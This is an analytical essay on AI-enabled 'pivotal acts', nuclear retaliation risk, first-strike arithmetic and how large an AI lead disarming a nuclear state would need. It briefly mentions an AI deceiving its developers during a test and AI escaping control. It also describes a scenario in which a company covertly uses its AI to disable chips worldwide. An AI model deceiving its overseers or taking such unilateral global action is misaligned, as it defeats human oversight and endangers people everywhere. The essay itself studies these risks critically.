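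Much of the disagreement depends on the time between convincing evidence of danger and the first catastrophic AI. With several years, Critch's approach seems clearly better, and it carries much less nuclear risk. With three months, governments might not agree on anything. *pivotal acts means something specific* also objects that the term itself pushes people toward heroic single actions, which usually aren't how complex systems become safer.

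### Milder versions

Some acts would be meant to influence governments' choices rather than take those choices away. Barnett and Scher list several nonviolent routes to a strategic advantage, including demonstrating capabilities, sharing benefits, and convincing others that AI is likely to escape control.

An AI could help persuade governments by finding better evidence and explaining it clearly. If it does this openly, there is nothing to retaliate against. But a government that worries about foreign plots against its rule might regard secret manipulation of its officials or a flood of propaganda as an attack on the regime. Critch counts media campaigns designed to shut down competitors as a form of sabotage.

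A developer could also expose dangers, for example by letting foreign experts watch its AI deceive the people who built it during a test. This might persuade a government that its own program is unsafe, which would be more useful than making it fear the American one. A demonstration of the AI's power could instead convince the government to go faster. The safest demonstrations are probably those that a foreign laboratory can repeat on its own models.

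An AI might help states verify an agreement by designing instruments that detect large training runs or by checking inspection data. This removes most motives for retaliation, because each government has consented and can see what it is getting in return. A state might still suspect the instruments were for spying, especially if a rival's AI had designed them, so it would want its own experts to build and test them.

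*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful middle course in which the first governments to control AGI declare a moratorium on building more, share the benefits widely, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. If the United States and China did this together, the most likely pair of opponents would be on the same side. Russia might still see the arrangement as two nuclear-armed rivals ganging up on it.

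Yudkowsky would presumably answer that none of these mild measures would stop a determined developer six months later. He may be right about any single measure carried out by one company. Mild measures rely on governments to stop developers, so they can succeed only if governments want to stop them.

### The first day

Suppose an American company, without telling its government, uses its AI to disable advanced AI chips in every country, including the United States. The company does about as much as it can to avoid provoking retaliation. It leaves ordinary computers and all known nuclear systems alone, and it plans to admit responsibility after six hours. It keeps one AI running to prevent anyone from replacing the chips.

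In the first hour, nobody outside the company knows any of this.

| Government | What it knows | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its AI companies have stopped working, but its nuclear forces report normally | A Chinese attack, with more to follow |
| China | Its own AI companies have stopped too, and the United States leads in hacking | The first use of an American superintelligence |
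| Russia | It has lost little AI, but both other governments are clearly alarmed | Interference with its missile warning or command systems |

Each government takes precautions. The United States puts more bombers on alert. China starts moving some of its stored warheads to its missiles. Russian commanders check their communications and send more mobile launchers out of their bases. Each step is sensible for a government that fears for its forces, but the other two governments may see it as preparation for a strike.

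The announcement comes in the sixth hour. American leaders are relieved that China didn't attack them, then realize they may get the blame. The Chinese government hears an American company say that Washington knew nothing, but it would expect the same statement if Washington had ordered the act. Russian leaders can see an advantage in everyone losing a race that Russia was never going to win. But the company's AI could threaten Russia as easily as China, and they have no more reason than the Chinese to trust it.

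By evening, each government has to decide what to do about the AI that is still running. Nuclear use is unlikely because tests suggest that China's and Russia's weapons work, a strike wouldn't bring the chips back, and copies of the AI might survive it. Both governments can wait a day, as long as they expect that they can still retaliate tomorrow. China probably disperses its forces further and demands that the United States shut the AI down. Russia probably supports the demand and keeps its own forces on alert.

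An unrelated accident could change this. If a Russian radar lost contact for ten minutes that evening, officers who would normally suspect a broken cable might suspect the company's AI.

The American president has the hardest decision, which is whether to seize the AI and keep it running or shut it down. Keeping it running would make the United States the enemy that the Chinese and Russian governments had feared since that morning. Shutting it down in front of their inspectors would probably calm them most, although they couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. A shutdown would also leave every country free to start making chips again.

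## What would it take to disarm a nuclear state?

An attacker that can't count on its victim's restraint could try to remove the victim's means of retaliation. Against a major nuclear power, the attacker would have to disable almost all of hundreds of targets, some of them hidden, in an attack that nobody can rehearse. A well-known 2006 study argued that the United States was close to being able to do this to Russia and China. The claim was disputed then, and it is much harder to believe about China now.

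### Why destroying 99% may not be enough

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 1,796 warheads deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. If an attacker destroyed 99% of them, about 18 would be left.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard a decision that led to one hydrogen bomb hitting one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter (2016), who quote Bundy in a study of American nuclear strategy toward China, estimate that ten medium-sized warheads on the centers of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's GDP.

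Military planners sometimes accept a lower standard because they are thinking about damage limitation, which Glaser and Fetter distinguish from deterrence. If a president believes that an enemy is about to launch everything it has, striking first replaces a possible full attack with a certain but weaker one, and reducing American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million could matter a great deal. But a president who is deciding whether to start a war for some other reason has to compare those 10 to 40 million deaths with none. In the late 1960s an American defense secretary wrote that a reduction of this size would make the Soviets "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this was probably wrong, because it is hard to name anything a president would do if it meant 10 to 40 million deaths but not if it meant 120 million.

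In studies of damage limitation, a first strike succeeds if it reduces the harm from a nuclear attack that was expected anyway. A government that strikes to stop a rival's AI program normally isn't facing such an attack, so any retaliation would be harm it could have avoided by not striking. Its strike therefore has to meet a higher standard, unless it thinks the rival's AI is about as dangerous as a nuclear attack.

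A disarming strike with nuclear weapons would itself be a nuclear war, even if nobody fired back. Glaser and Fetter cite research suggesting that crop losses from a nuclear war in South Asia could put a billion people at risk of starvation, and a strike on Russia would involve far larger arsenals.

### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda's estimates, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), are for January 2026. "Usable" warheads include those in storage but not retired ones.

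| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 long-range land missiles (silo and mobile), 13 submarines, about 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | About 34 | About 340 silos, 130 long-range mobile launchers, 6 submarines, 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines, 50 aircraft |
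| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines |
| India | 190 | About 12 | Aircraft, land missiles, a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | Aircraft, land missiles |
| Israel | 90 | None | Aircraft, land missiles, probably submarines |
| North Korea | About 60 | None | Land missiles |

The table leaves out shorter-range weapons. Russia has nearly 1,800 warheads for them. China has about 300 mobile launchers for a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda think about a third have a nuclear role. The Chinese missiles can't reach the American mainland but can reach American allies and bases in Asia, so an American strike that protected only American cities would still leave Japan exposed.

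All these figures are uncertain. In March 2026 the commander of American strategic forces told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than Kristensen and Korda estimate. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Intelligence agencies know more than the public does, but governments are becoming more secretive, and an attacker that has to destroy every weapon needs a complete count.

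### Warheads are not the same as targets

To disarm a state, an attacker would have to destroy or disable its silos, mobile launchers, submarines, airfields and storage sites. There can be far fewer or far more of these targets than warheads.

The United States has about 970 warheads on its submarines. Two of the 14 boats are usually in long-term maintenance without missiles, so the other 12 carry an average of about 80 warheads each. American land-based missiles carry 400 deployed warheads, one in each of 400 silos. The submarines therefore carry more than twice as many warheads and present far fewer targets, but their locations are hidden.

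China has more silos than warheads to put in them. Kristensen and Korda assign about 150 warheads to its 320 newest silos. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of these silos with missiles, but no public evidence shows that any of those missiles carry nuclear warheads. An attacker that couldn't tell which silos were armed would have to treat all 320 as if they were.

The number of targets also depends on a state's alert level. Britain normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. Of the other three, one is in overhaul and two could go to sea in a crisis. China keeps most of its warheads in storage. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020), it would raise its alert level only in a security crisis. Once it had moved warheads to mobile launchers, an attacker would have many more targets, and they would be harder to find.

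RAND researchers, whom Glaser and Fetter cite, estimated in 2015 that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive a US strike on China's nuclear forces in 2017 if those forces were at low alert, and 41 to 72 would survive if they were at high alert.

Attacking a state's AI program before the nuclear forces that protect it would probably put those forces on alert and make them harder to destroy. Attacking both at once would avoid that, but the state could no longer see the attack on its AI program as limited.

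### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has probability p of destroying each of N targets, and the outcome at one target does not affect the others. The chance that none survives is then pᴺ, which falls quickly as N grows.

| Targets | Chance none survives if p = 95% | If p = 99% | If p = 99.9% | p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.49% |
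| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% | 99.90% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% | 74% | 99.983% |

An attacker that faced 300 targets, fewer than the number of American silos, and had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one would have about a one in four chance of missing at least one. To be 95% confident of destroying them all, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 5,800. For comparison, Glaser and Fetter consider 80% a reasonable estimate of how reliably a Chinese long-range missile would launch.

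Missile defenses give the attacker a second chance to stop any weapons that survive its strike. Suppose the victim has 300 weapons and the attacker destroys 97% of them, leaving about nine. If the attacker's defenses then intercept 90% of those, the expected number that arrive is 0.9.

Even if fewer than one weapon arrives on average, the attacker is more likely than not to suffer at least one nuclear explosion. Each of the 300 weapons has a 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.3% chance of surviving the strike and getting through the defenses, so the chance that none arrives is 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41%.

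### When many things fail together

The formula assumes that failures are independent, and in a real attack they wouldn't be.

Submarines are the clearest example. Suppose Russia has five missile submarines at sea with 64 warheads each, roughly the average load for its boats in service, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. The attacker then has a 77% chance of sinking all five. The expected number of surviving warheads is 16, but the actual number would be either zero or at least 64.

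Failures can also have a shared cause. If weapons fail independently 10% of the time, two aimed at the same target both fail only 1% of the time, so an attacker can make up for unreliable weapons by using more of them. That doesn't help if the target isn't where the attacker thinks it is, because every weapon then misses. The attacker might also misjudge how quickly the victim can react, or not know about a whole class of the victim's weapons. If there is a 5% chance of any such mistake, a strike that would otherwise be certain to work has at most a 95% chance of disarming the victim, and one that would otherwise have a 95% chance has at most about a 90% chance.

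Governments have failed to locate an adversary's weapons before. In 1962 American leaders didn't know about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States had complete control of the air over Iraq and flew roughly 1,000 sorties in search of about 30 mobile missile launchers. According to Glaser and Fetter, it never confirmed destroying one, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. They caution that the comparison with China is imperfect, partly because the United States had not studied Iraq's launch sites beforehand and was using conventional weapons, which have to hit much closer to the target than nuclear ones.

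Ukraine's surprise drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 was very successful, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's nuclear-capable bomber fleet shrank only from about 67 to about 60 over the year. Ukraine was not trying to disarm Russia, but the attack gives some idea of how far even a very successful raid can fall short of destroying a whole fleet.

Shared causes can raise the chance of complete success as well as lower it. In the earlier example, nine weapons survived on average and the defenses, missing at random, stopped 90% of them. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that every interceptor works and a 10% chance that the victim's decoys fool them all. The expected number of arrivals is still 0.9, but the chance that nothing arrives rises from 41% to about 90%. Someone who looked only at that chance would much prefer the second defense, but when it fails, about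 nine warheads get through instead of one or two.

An attacker can test its missiles and interceptors one at a time, but nobody can check beforehand whether it has found every submarine. Part of the risk is therefore that it strikes because it wrongly believes it has found them all.

### The argument that a disarming strike is possible

Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that these obstacles are not decisive. In *The End of MAD* (2006), they built a simple model of an American nuclear first strike and concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably disarm the long-range forces of Russia and China. They attributed this to steady improvements in American weapons, the sharp decline of Russia's forces, and the "glacial pace" of China's modernization. They expected the balance to keep moving in America's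 favor.

The model assumed a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime alert. This is close to the best case for the attacker, since more submarines would be in port and more mobile missiles in their garrisons. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a critical reply on a website about Russian nuclear forces, points out that the claim is literally about destroying every Russian strategic launcher. Blair and Yali (2006) also rejected the claim.

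Lieber and Press widened the argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They say that more accurate missiles have made hardened silos less useful and that better remote sensing has made nuclear weapons harder to hide. They trace both changes to the computer revolution, so they expect the changes to extend beyond one country's arsenal or one generation of weapons.

The general point about technology has held up better than the 2006 forecast. China is no longer modernizing slowly. By Kristensen and Korda's count, it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era forces. A state can respond to better sensors and more accurate missiles by building more launchers, spreading them out or raising its alert level, so whether the attacker gains overall depends on which side adapts faster.

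In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) considered how the United States should respond to China's growing arsenal. They advised it to rethink its core nuclear missions, including its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, and thought this might avoid the costs and risks of a new arms competition. Threatening cities takes far fewer weapons than trying to destroy every launcher in two large countries.

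### Could the United States limit the damage from China?

Glaser and Fetter reached a more skeptical conclusion about China when its arsenal was much smaller. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with about 20 in silos and about 25 on mobile launchers.

If American intelligence had found all the silos, there was a 55% to 95% chance that no silo missile would survive an American nuclear strike, and at least a 90% chance that no more than one would.

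Glaser and Fetter judged that China's mobile missiles would probably survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis, avoided detection and could still send launch orders after an attack. If all 25 survived and 80% launched successfully, 20 would head for the United States. The United States then had, or was deploying, 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired two at each warhead and each interceptor had a 30% chance of success, any given warhead would have a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of getting through, so about ten would arrive. If China also used decoys and attacked the radars that guide the interceptors, most of the 20 would arrive.

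An American strike could have prevented the worst outcomes, but it would not have given the United States freedom to attack China. Glaser and Fetter set two thresholds for meaningful damage limitation. The higher is equivalent to 40 one-megaton explosions on cities, which would kill about 20% of Americans. The lower is ten warheads on ten cities. The United States could still keep the damage below the higher threshold, but apparently not below the lower one.

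They expected even the higher standard to become unachievable once China had about 100 mobile missiles, which projections at the time said would happen around 2030. China passed that number early. Kristensen and Korda count about 130 long-range mobile launchers in January 2026.

Destroying every silo has also become much harder. The range of 55% to 95% for destroying all 20 silos implies a success rate of about 97% to 99.7% for each one. If the same rates applied to today's roughly 340 silos, and failures were independent, the chance that none survived would be between practically zero and about 42%. Many of the silos may be empty, but the attacker would have to know which ones.

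China's submarines are still the weakest part of its nuclear force, though less so than before. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter considered them highly vulnerable because they were noisy and their missiles couldn't reach the American mainland from waters near China. All six submarines now carry a missile with a range of more than 10,000 kilometers, so they can threaten some American cities from waters closer to China. The quieter class meant to replace them appears to be late.

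Glaser and Fetter think China can defeat American efforts to disarm it, but this depends largely on China adopting good practices and countermeasures. If China reacted slowly or its communications failed, the American strike would work much better than they predict. They also set aside a surprise attack in peacetime because they find it politically implausible. That assumption is reasonable for most disputes, but it may not hold for a government that has secretly decided to stop a superintelligence.

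They advised the United States to give up on damage limitation against China. They thought its benefits were small and that pursuing it would strain relations and give China reasons to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. A state that tried to build a disarming capability for use against AI programs would face the same problem, since it would make its rivals more nervous for years before it had anything that worked.

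### Can a vulnerable arsenal still deter?

China's history suggests that a state can deter attack with much less than assured retaliation. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and finds that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in these cases. Wu concludes that China's own standard for effective deterrence is very low.

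In earlier work, Wu uses "first strike uncertainty" to mean an attacker's doubt about whether it can destroy a state's entire nuclear arsenal. For an attacker facing China, this uncertainty was just above zero after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and has been rising toward 100% since. At some point it became large enough to deter an attack. Wu replaces the Cold War question of how much is enough with "how uncertain is enough?" and does not expect to find an exact number.

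Even a small arsenal can leave an attacker quite uncertain of destroying every weapon. If a state has only 20 weapons and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, at least one still has a 64% chance of surviving. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes the optimistic position that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, because a small probability of retaliation is enough to put an attacker off.

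The chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Neither the Soviet Union in 1984 nor the United States in 2010 had a strong reason to attack China, so even a modest chance of losing a city probably outweighed anything they could gain. Wu's finding is weaker evidence about what would deter an attacker that thinks it is preventing human extinction.

Lieber and Press's results and Wu's both suggest that China's nuclear forces were quite vulnerable in the 2000s. Lieber and Press disagree with Wu mainly about how much that vulnerability matters when nobody can be sure of it.

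### Launching before the strike lands

If the victim launches on warning, a disarming strike destroys empty silos. The United States and Russia have long kept some missiles on high alert for this reason, and China seems to be moving in the same direction. In 2016, specialists on China disagreed about whether it had adopted launch on warning or was still debating it. Since 2022, the Pentagon has judged that China is putting into practice an "early warning counterstrike" strategy. The Pentagon's 2025 report, as Kristensen and Korda summarize it, says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the warning before the missiles landed.

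Suppose there is a 20% chance that the victim's leaders receive the warning, believe it and fire in time. Even a strike that would destroy every silo then has at most an 80% chance of success. Failure is also much worse, because the attacker faces most of the missiles that were ready to fire rather than a handful that survived the strike.

The attacker can't easily estimate that 20%. Leaders might doubt the warning or decide to wait, and Glaser and Fetter stress that any system could launch when there is no attack or fail to launch when there is one. China's no-first-use policy, reaffirmed in November 2025, doesn't help much with the estimate, since Chinese leaders could regard firing at a country whose missiles are already in the air as retaliation.

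Launch on warning is less useful against an attack that doesn't involve missiles. Satellites designed to detect rocket exhaust wouldn't detect a cyberattack on the command system, for instance, which is one reason the capabilities of future AI matter so much here.

### Retaliation without the leader

An attacker could instead try decapitation, which means killing the leaders or cutting their communications so that nobody can order a launch. It looks easier because there are far fewer leaders than launchers.

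States can hide or move their leaders, build backup communications, and arrange for retaliation to go ahead without the leader. President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach the president. A British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, and the prime minister may have told the commanders not to fire. But an attacker who had killed everyone in the British government would still have to worry about retaliation from a submarine at sea.

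The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that people in the West often call "Dead Hand". By most accounts it was only partly automatic. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small group of officers in a protected bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. It is unclear how the automatic strike in North Korea's 2022 law would work in practice.

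These arrangements make decapitation a very uncertain way to disarm a nuclear state. They are usually secret, so the attacker may not know how many people can order a launch or what happens if all of them stop communicating. A partly successful attack could trigger the launch it was meant to prevent.

Glaser and Fetter warn that giving launch authority to many officers early in a crisis raises the chance that one of them launches without permission. A government that feared decapitation by a rival's AI would have a strong reason to accept that risk, and doing so would make the crisis more dangerous for everyone, including the attacker.

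### Other countries' weapons

Disarming one state may not end the danger, because its allies can have nuclear weapons too.

Britain and France are the clearest case of nuclear states that an attacker might have to disarm together. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they stated that their nuclear forces are independent but "can be coordinated" and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Officials from the two countries now meet in a joint steering group, and the cooperation could include coordinating submarine patrols. An attacker that disarmed only one of them would still face the other. An attacker that managed to disarm the United States would have to consider whether Britain or France might retaliate, although neither has promised to do so for an attack on America.

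Some weapons are also on allies' territory. The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in five or six European countries, so disarming it completely would mean attacking those countries too. Belarus says it hosts Russian nuclear warheads, but Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of this.

China has fewer nuclear-armed allies. Its 1961 treaty with North Korea commits each country to give military help if the other is attacked, and North Korea signed a similar treaty with Russia in 2024. Nobody knows whether Kim Jong Un would risk his country for China or Russia. Russia has no such treaty with China, but after a disarming strike on China, Russia's leaders would not know whether their country was next, and they might act before finding out.

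The problem is worst for a pivotal act that affects every country. An American attacker that wanted to rule out nuclear retaliation would have to disarm eight other states, including two close allies. Even with an independent 95% chance of fully disarming each one, it would have only about a 66% chance of disarming all eight.

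## How large an AI lead would disarming require?

Disarming a major nuclear power would probably take an AI lead of several years, if any lead would be enough. The United States is ahead of China by months. Analysts disagree about whether AI could make a disarming strike work, and much of their disagreement is about whether the leader could design, produce and deploy new military systems before the defender notices and adapts.

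### The case that deterrence survives

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They accept that AI could help an attacker find weapons, disrupt command systems and intercept missiles, but expect all three to remain extremely hard.

AI would most obviously help an attacker find weapons. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI could search them much faster. But even without good AI, a defender can make its launchers harder to find by covering roads with netting, building decoys, or driving the real launchers faster to enlarge the area an attacker has to search. Submarines are even harder to find. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said they sometimes collide underwater because they fail to detect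 each other.

The United States became unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough to permit a disarming strike. Still, the episode is an example of a nuclear superpower taking years to adapt.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground. An attacker would need to maintain access while the defender used its own AI to look for intruders. Even a successful intrusion might only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the delay ended.

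Missile defense is mainly a problem of cost. Winter-Levy mentions a system discussed in the United States that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. An AI could learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need good data, and adversaries could rig their missile tests to mislead it. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons another way, such as with the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing.

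The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the tracking problems may be impossible to compute, however good the AI is, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make so strong a claim.

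The testing argument is probably the best of these, because greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. A better AI could build better simulations, but its owner would still have to guess how closely they matched forces that another state had spent decades hiding. The countermeasures argument is weaker, since it assumes the defender sees the danger in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge this and say that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation.

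Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether deterrence would hold. They point out that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards and not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though an AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate its potential impact, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

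### The case that a large lead could break it

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026, AI Frontiers) argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly financial. An attacker would want very large fleets of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. Much of the technology is known but too expensive to deploy in the necessary numbers. An AI that did most of the design, compliance and management work could make these fleets affordable, even without better robots.

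The argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, and the state with the missiles had no comparable AI, the defender would have the cost advantage.

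Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The side building interceptors would still have to spend more than its opponent if it needed two for each missile, or if the other side added cheap decoys.

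Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale looks at two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of about two or three, because the other 31% to 51% of spending would remain. Most of that pays for production. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut these remaining costs by 68% to 80%.

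Pimpale's partial answer is that components are expensive for the same reason as the finished product. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If that is typical, cheaper design would lower prices throughout the supply chain, though it would have less effect on the cost of metal, fuel and launch sites.

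The longer version, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a defense with about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands more on the ground to stop any missiles that survive the strike. Pimpale estimates that breakout would take two to five years from when a state achieves a sufficient AI lead. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it, and Pimpale is very uncertain which of them will be ahead.

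The LessWrong essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a reason to doubt that 100,000 interceptors would be enough. The defender doesn't know where a missile will be launched, so it has to spread its interceptors around the planet, and only some are close enough to any one launch. The essay estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, and far fewer of the faster missiles that a major power could build. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful strike, but not several hundred that China had launched on warning.

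The essay argues that an American attempt to disarm China would probably fail, because China has its own AI and could use it to strengthen its forces while its existing deterrent still worked. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so extra time would help it less. The essay predicts that Russia will lose most of its influence as AI-driven economies outgrow it, and may collapse politically as the Soviet Union did. It describes the smaller nuclear states as the most vulnerable to a disarming strike.

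If this is right, the lead an attacker needs depends on the target's AI industry as well as its missiles. The prediction about economic decline is less convincing. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet still can't force North Korea to do much against its will.

### When could AI do the design work?

Pimpale's scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work. Pimpale bases the timing partly on a measurement that AI systems in 2026 can handle one-hour tasks with 80% success, and expects AI to handle tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s.

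More recent evidence suggests faster progress. The research organization METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

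The jump from one hour to 27 is misleading, because METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, and its estimates for 80% success can be much lower. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. If the same ratio held for the newer models, 27 hours would correspond to about two hours at 80%. With a doubling every 3.6 months, two hours would become three eight-hour working days in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. That is still several years ahead of Pimpale's schedule.

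AI performance on real work may lag behind performance on these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the pace METR measures. The lag would be longer if AI is improving more slowly on real work, as Naam thinks.

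In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Most of this evidence concerns software and AI research, but Pimpale's argument also depends on AI that can design hardware. Pimpale calls current models poor at physical reasoning and notes that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. If design took 12 months of a 48-month program, and AI made design ten times faster but changed nothing else, the program would take about 37 months. AI could therefore arrive several years earlier than Pimpale assumed without bringing the finished weapons forward by nearly as much.

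### What evidence would count against each side?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani should become less confident if a navy using AI repeatedly found its own submarines in exercises while their crews tried to hide, if interceptors became cheaper much faster than missiles and decoys, or if AI research became fully automated. They already urge governments to watch for sudden jumps in a competitor's AI.

Pimpale's case would look much weaker if AI did most design work for several years but satellites and interceptors barely got cheaper. Persistently short leads would also count against it, since Pimpale says a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to get. If China were still seven months behind in the early 2030s, a breakout lasting several years would be hard to believe.

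Fearon's argument is harder to test because it rests on the impossibility of a full rehearsal, so good results in exercises wouldn't answer it. But he fairly objects that some writers on the other side assume AI could do anything physics doesn't forbid. If that were true, no defense would work, and evidence about today's weapons would be irrelevant.

The lack of a full test also leaves both sides unsure whether the attacker's strike would work.

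### A race between two times

An attacker's capability margin is how far its AI, and what it can build with it, exceeds what the defender can field in time. Winter-Levy proposes comparing how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. A window of vulnerability opens if

D + B + F < N + A

where D, B and F are the months the leader needs to design its new systems, build them and get its forces ready to use them. N is the number of months before the defender notices, and A is how long it then takes to adapt.

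The AI lead, L, affects this in two ways. It can make the leader faster, which lowers D and perhaps B. It can also delay the defender, if the defender can't adapt without AI as good as the leader had at the start. The defender then can't start adapting until it has both noticed the danger and caught up, so the larger of N and L replaces N.

Recent estimates of the American lead over China vary. Epoch AI's average is seven months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a lower figure from Mozilla for models whose weights anyone can download. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months. The example below uses seven months. Its other numbers are invented, including the 18 months the defender takes to adapt in every case.

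| | Visible build-up | Faster build-up | Hidden software improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is ready | Month 42 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| Defender notices | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Defender has adapted | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 42 |
| Window of vulnerability | None | 12 months | 33 months |

In the visible build-up, the leader spends six months on design, 30 on building and six on preparing its forces. The total of 42 months is near the middle of Pimpale's range. The defender sees new factories and many satellite launches, starts to adapt in month 12 and finishes a year before the leader is ready. To open a window, the leader would need an AI lead of more than 24 months, over three times the current one. If the defender could adapt with just netting, decoys and extra launchers, it wouldn't need AI equal to the leader's, so no AI lead could open a window by delaying it.

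The faster build-up produces a one-year window with the same seven-month lead. The leader benefits here from quick production. The lead doesn't directly delay the defender, because by the time the defender notices the danger, it already has AI as good as the leader had at the start. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate that the Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build, and considers that estimate generous. Having everything ready in 18 months would therefore require the United States to build much faster. Fearon, although skeptical about disarming strikes, also thinks AI's most important military effect may be on the efficiency of defense industries.

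The hidden improvement comes from using AI to get more out of intelligence the leader already collects, so it needs no new factories. Winter-Levy notes that other states might not realize this had happened. The window is long but less useful, because the leader knows more about where the weapons are but has no new interceptors to stop the ones it misses.

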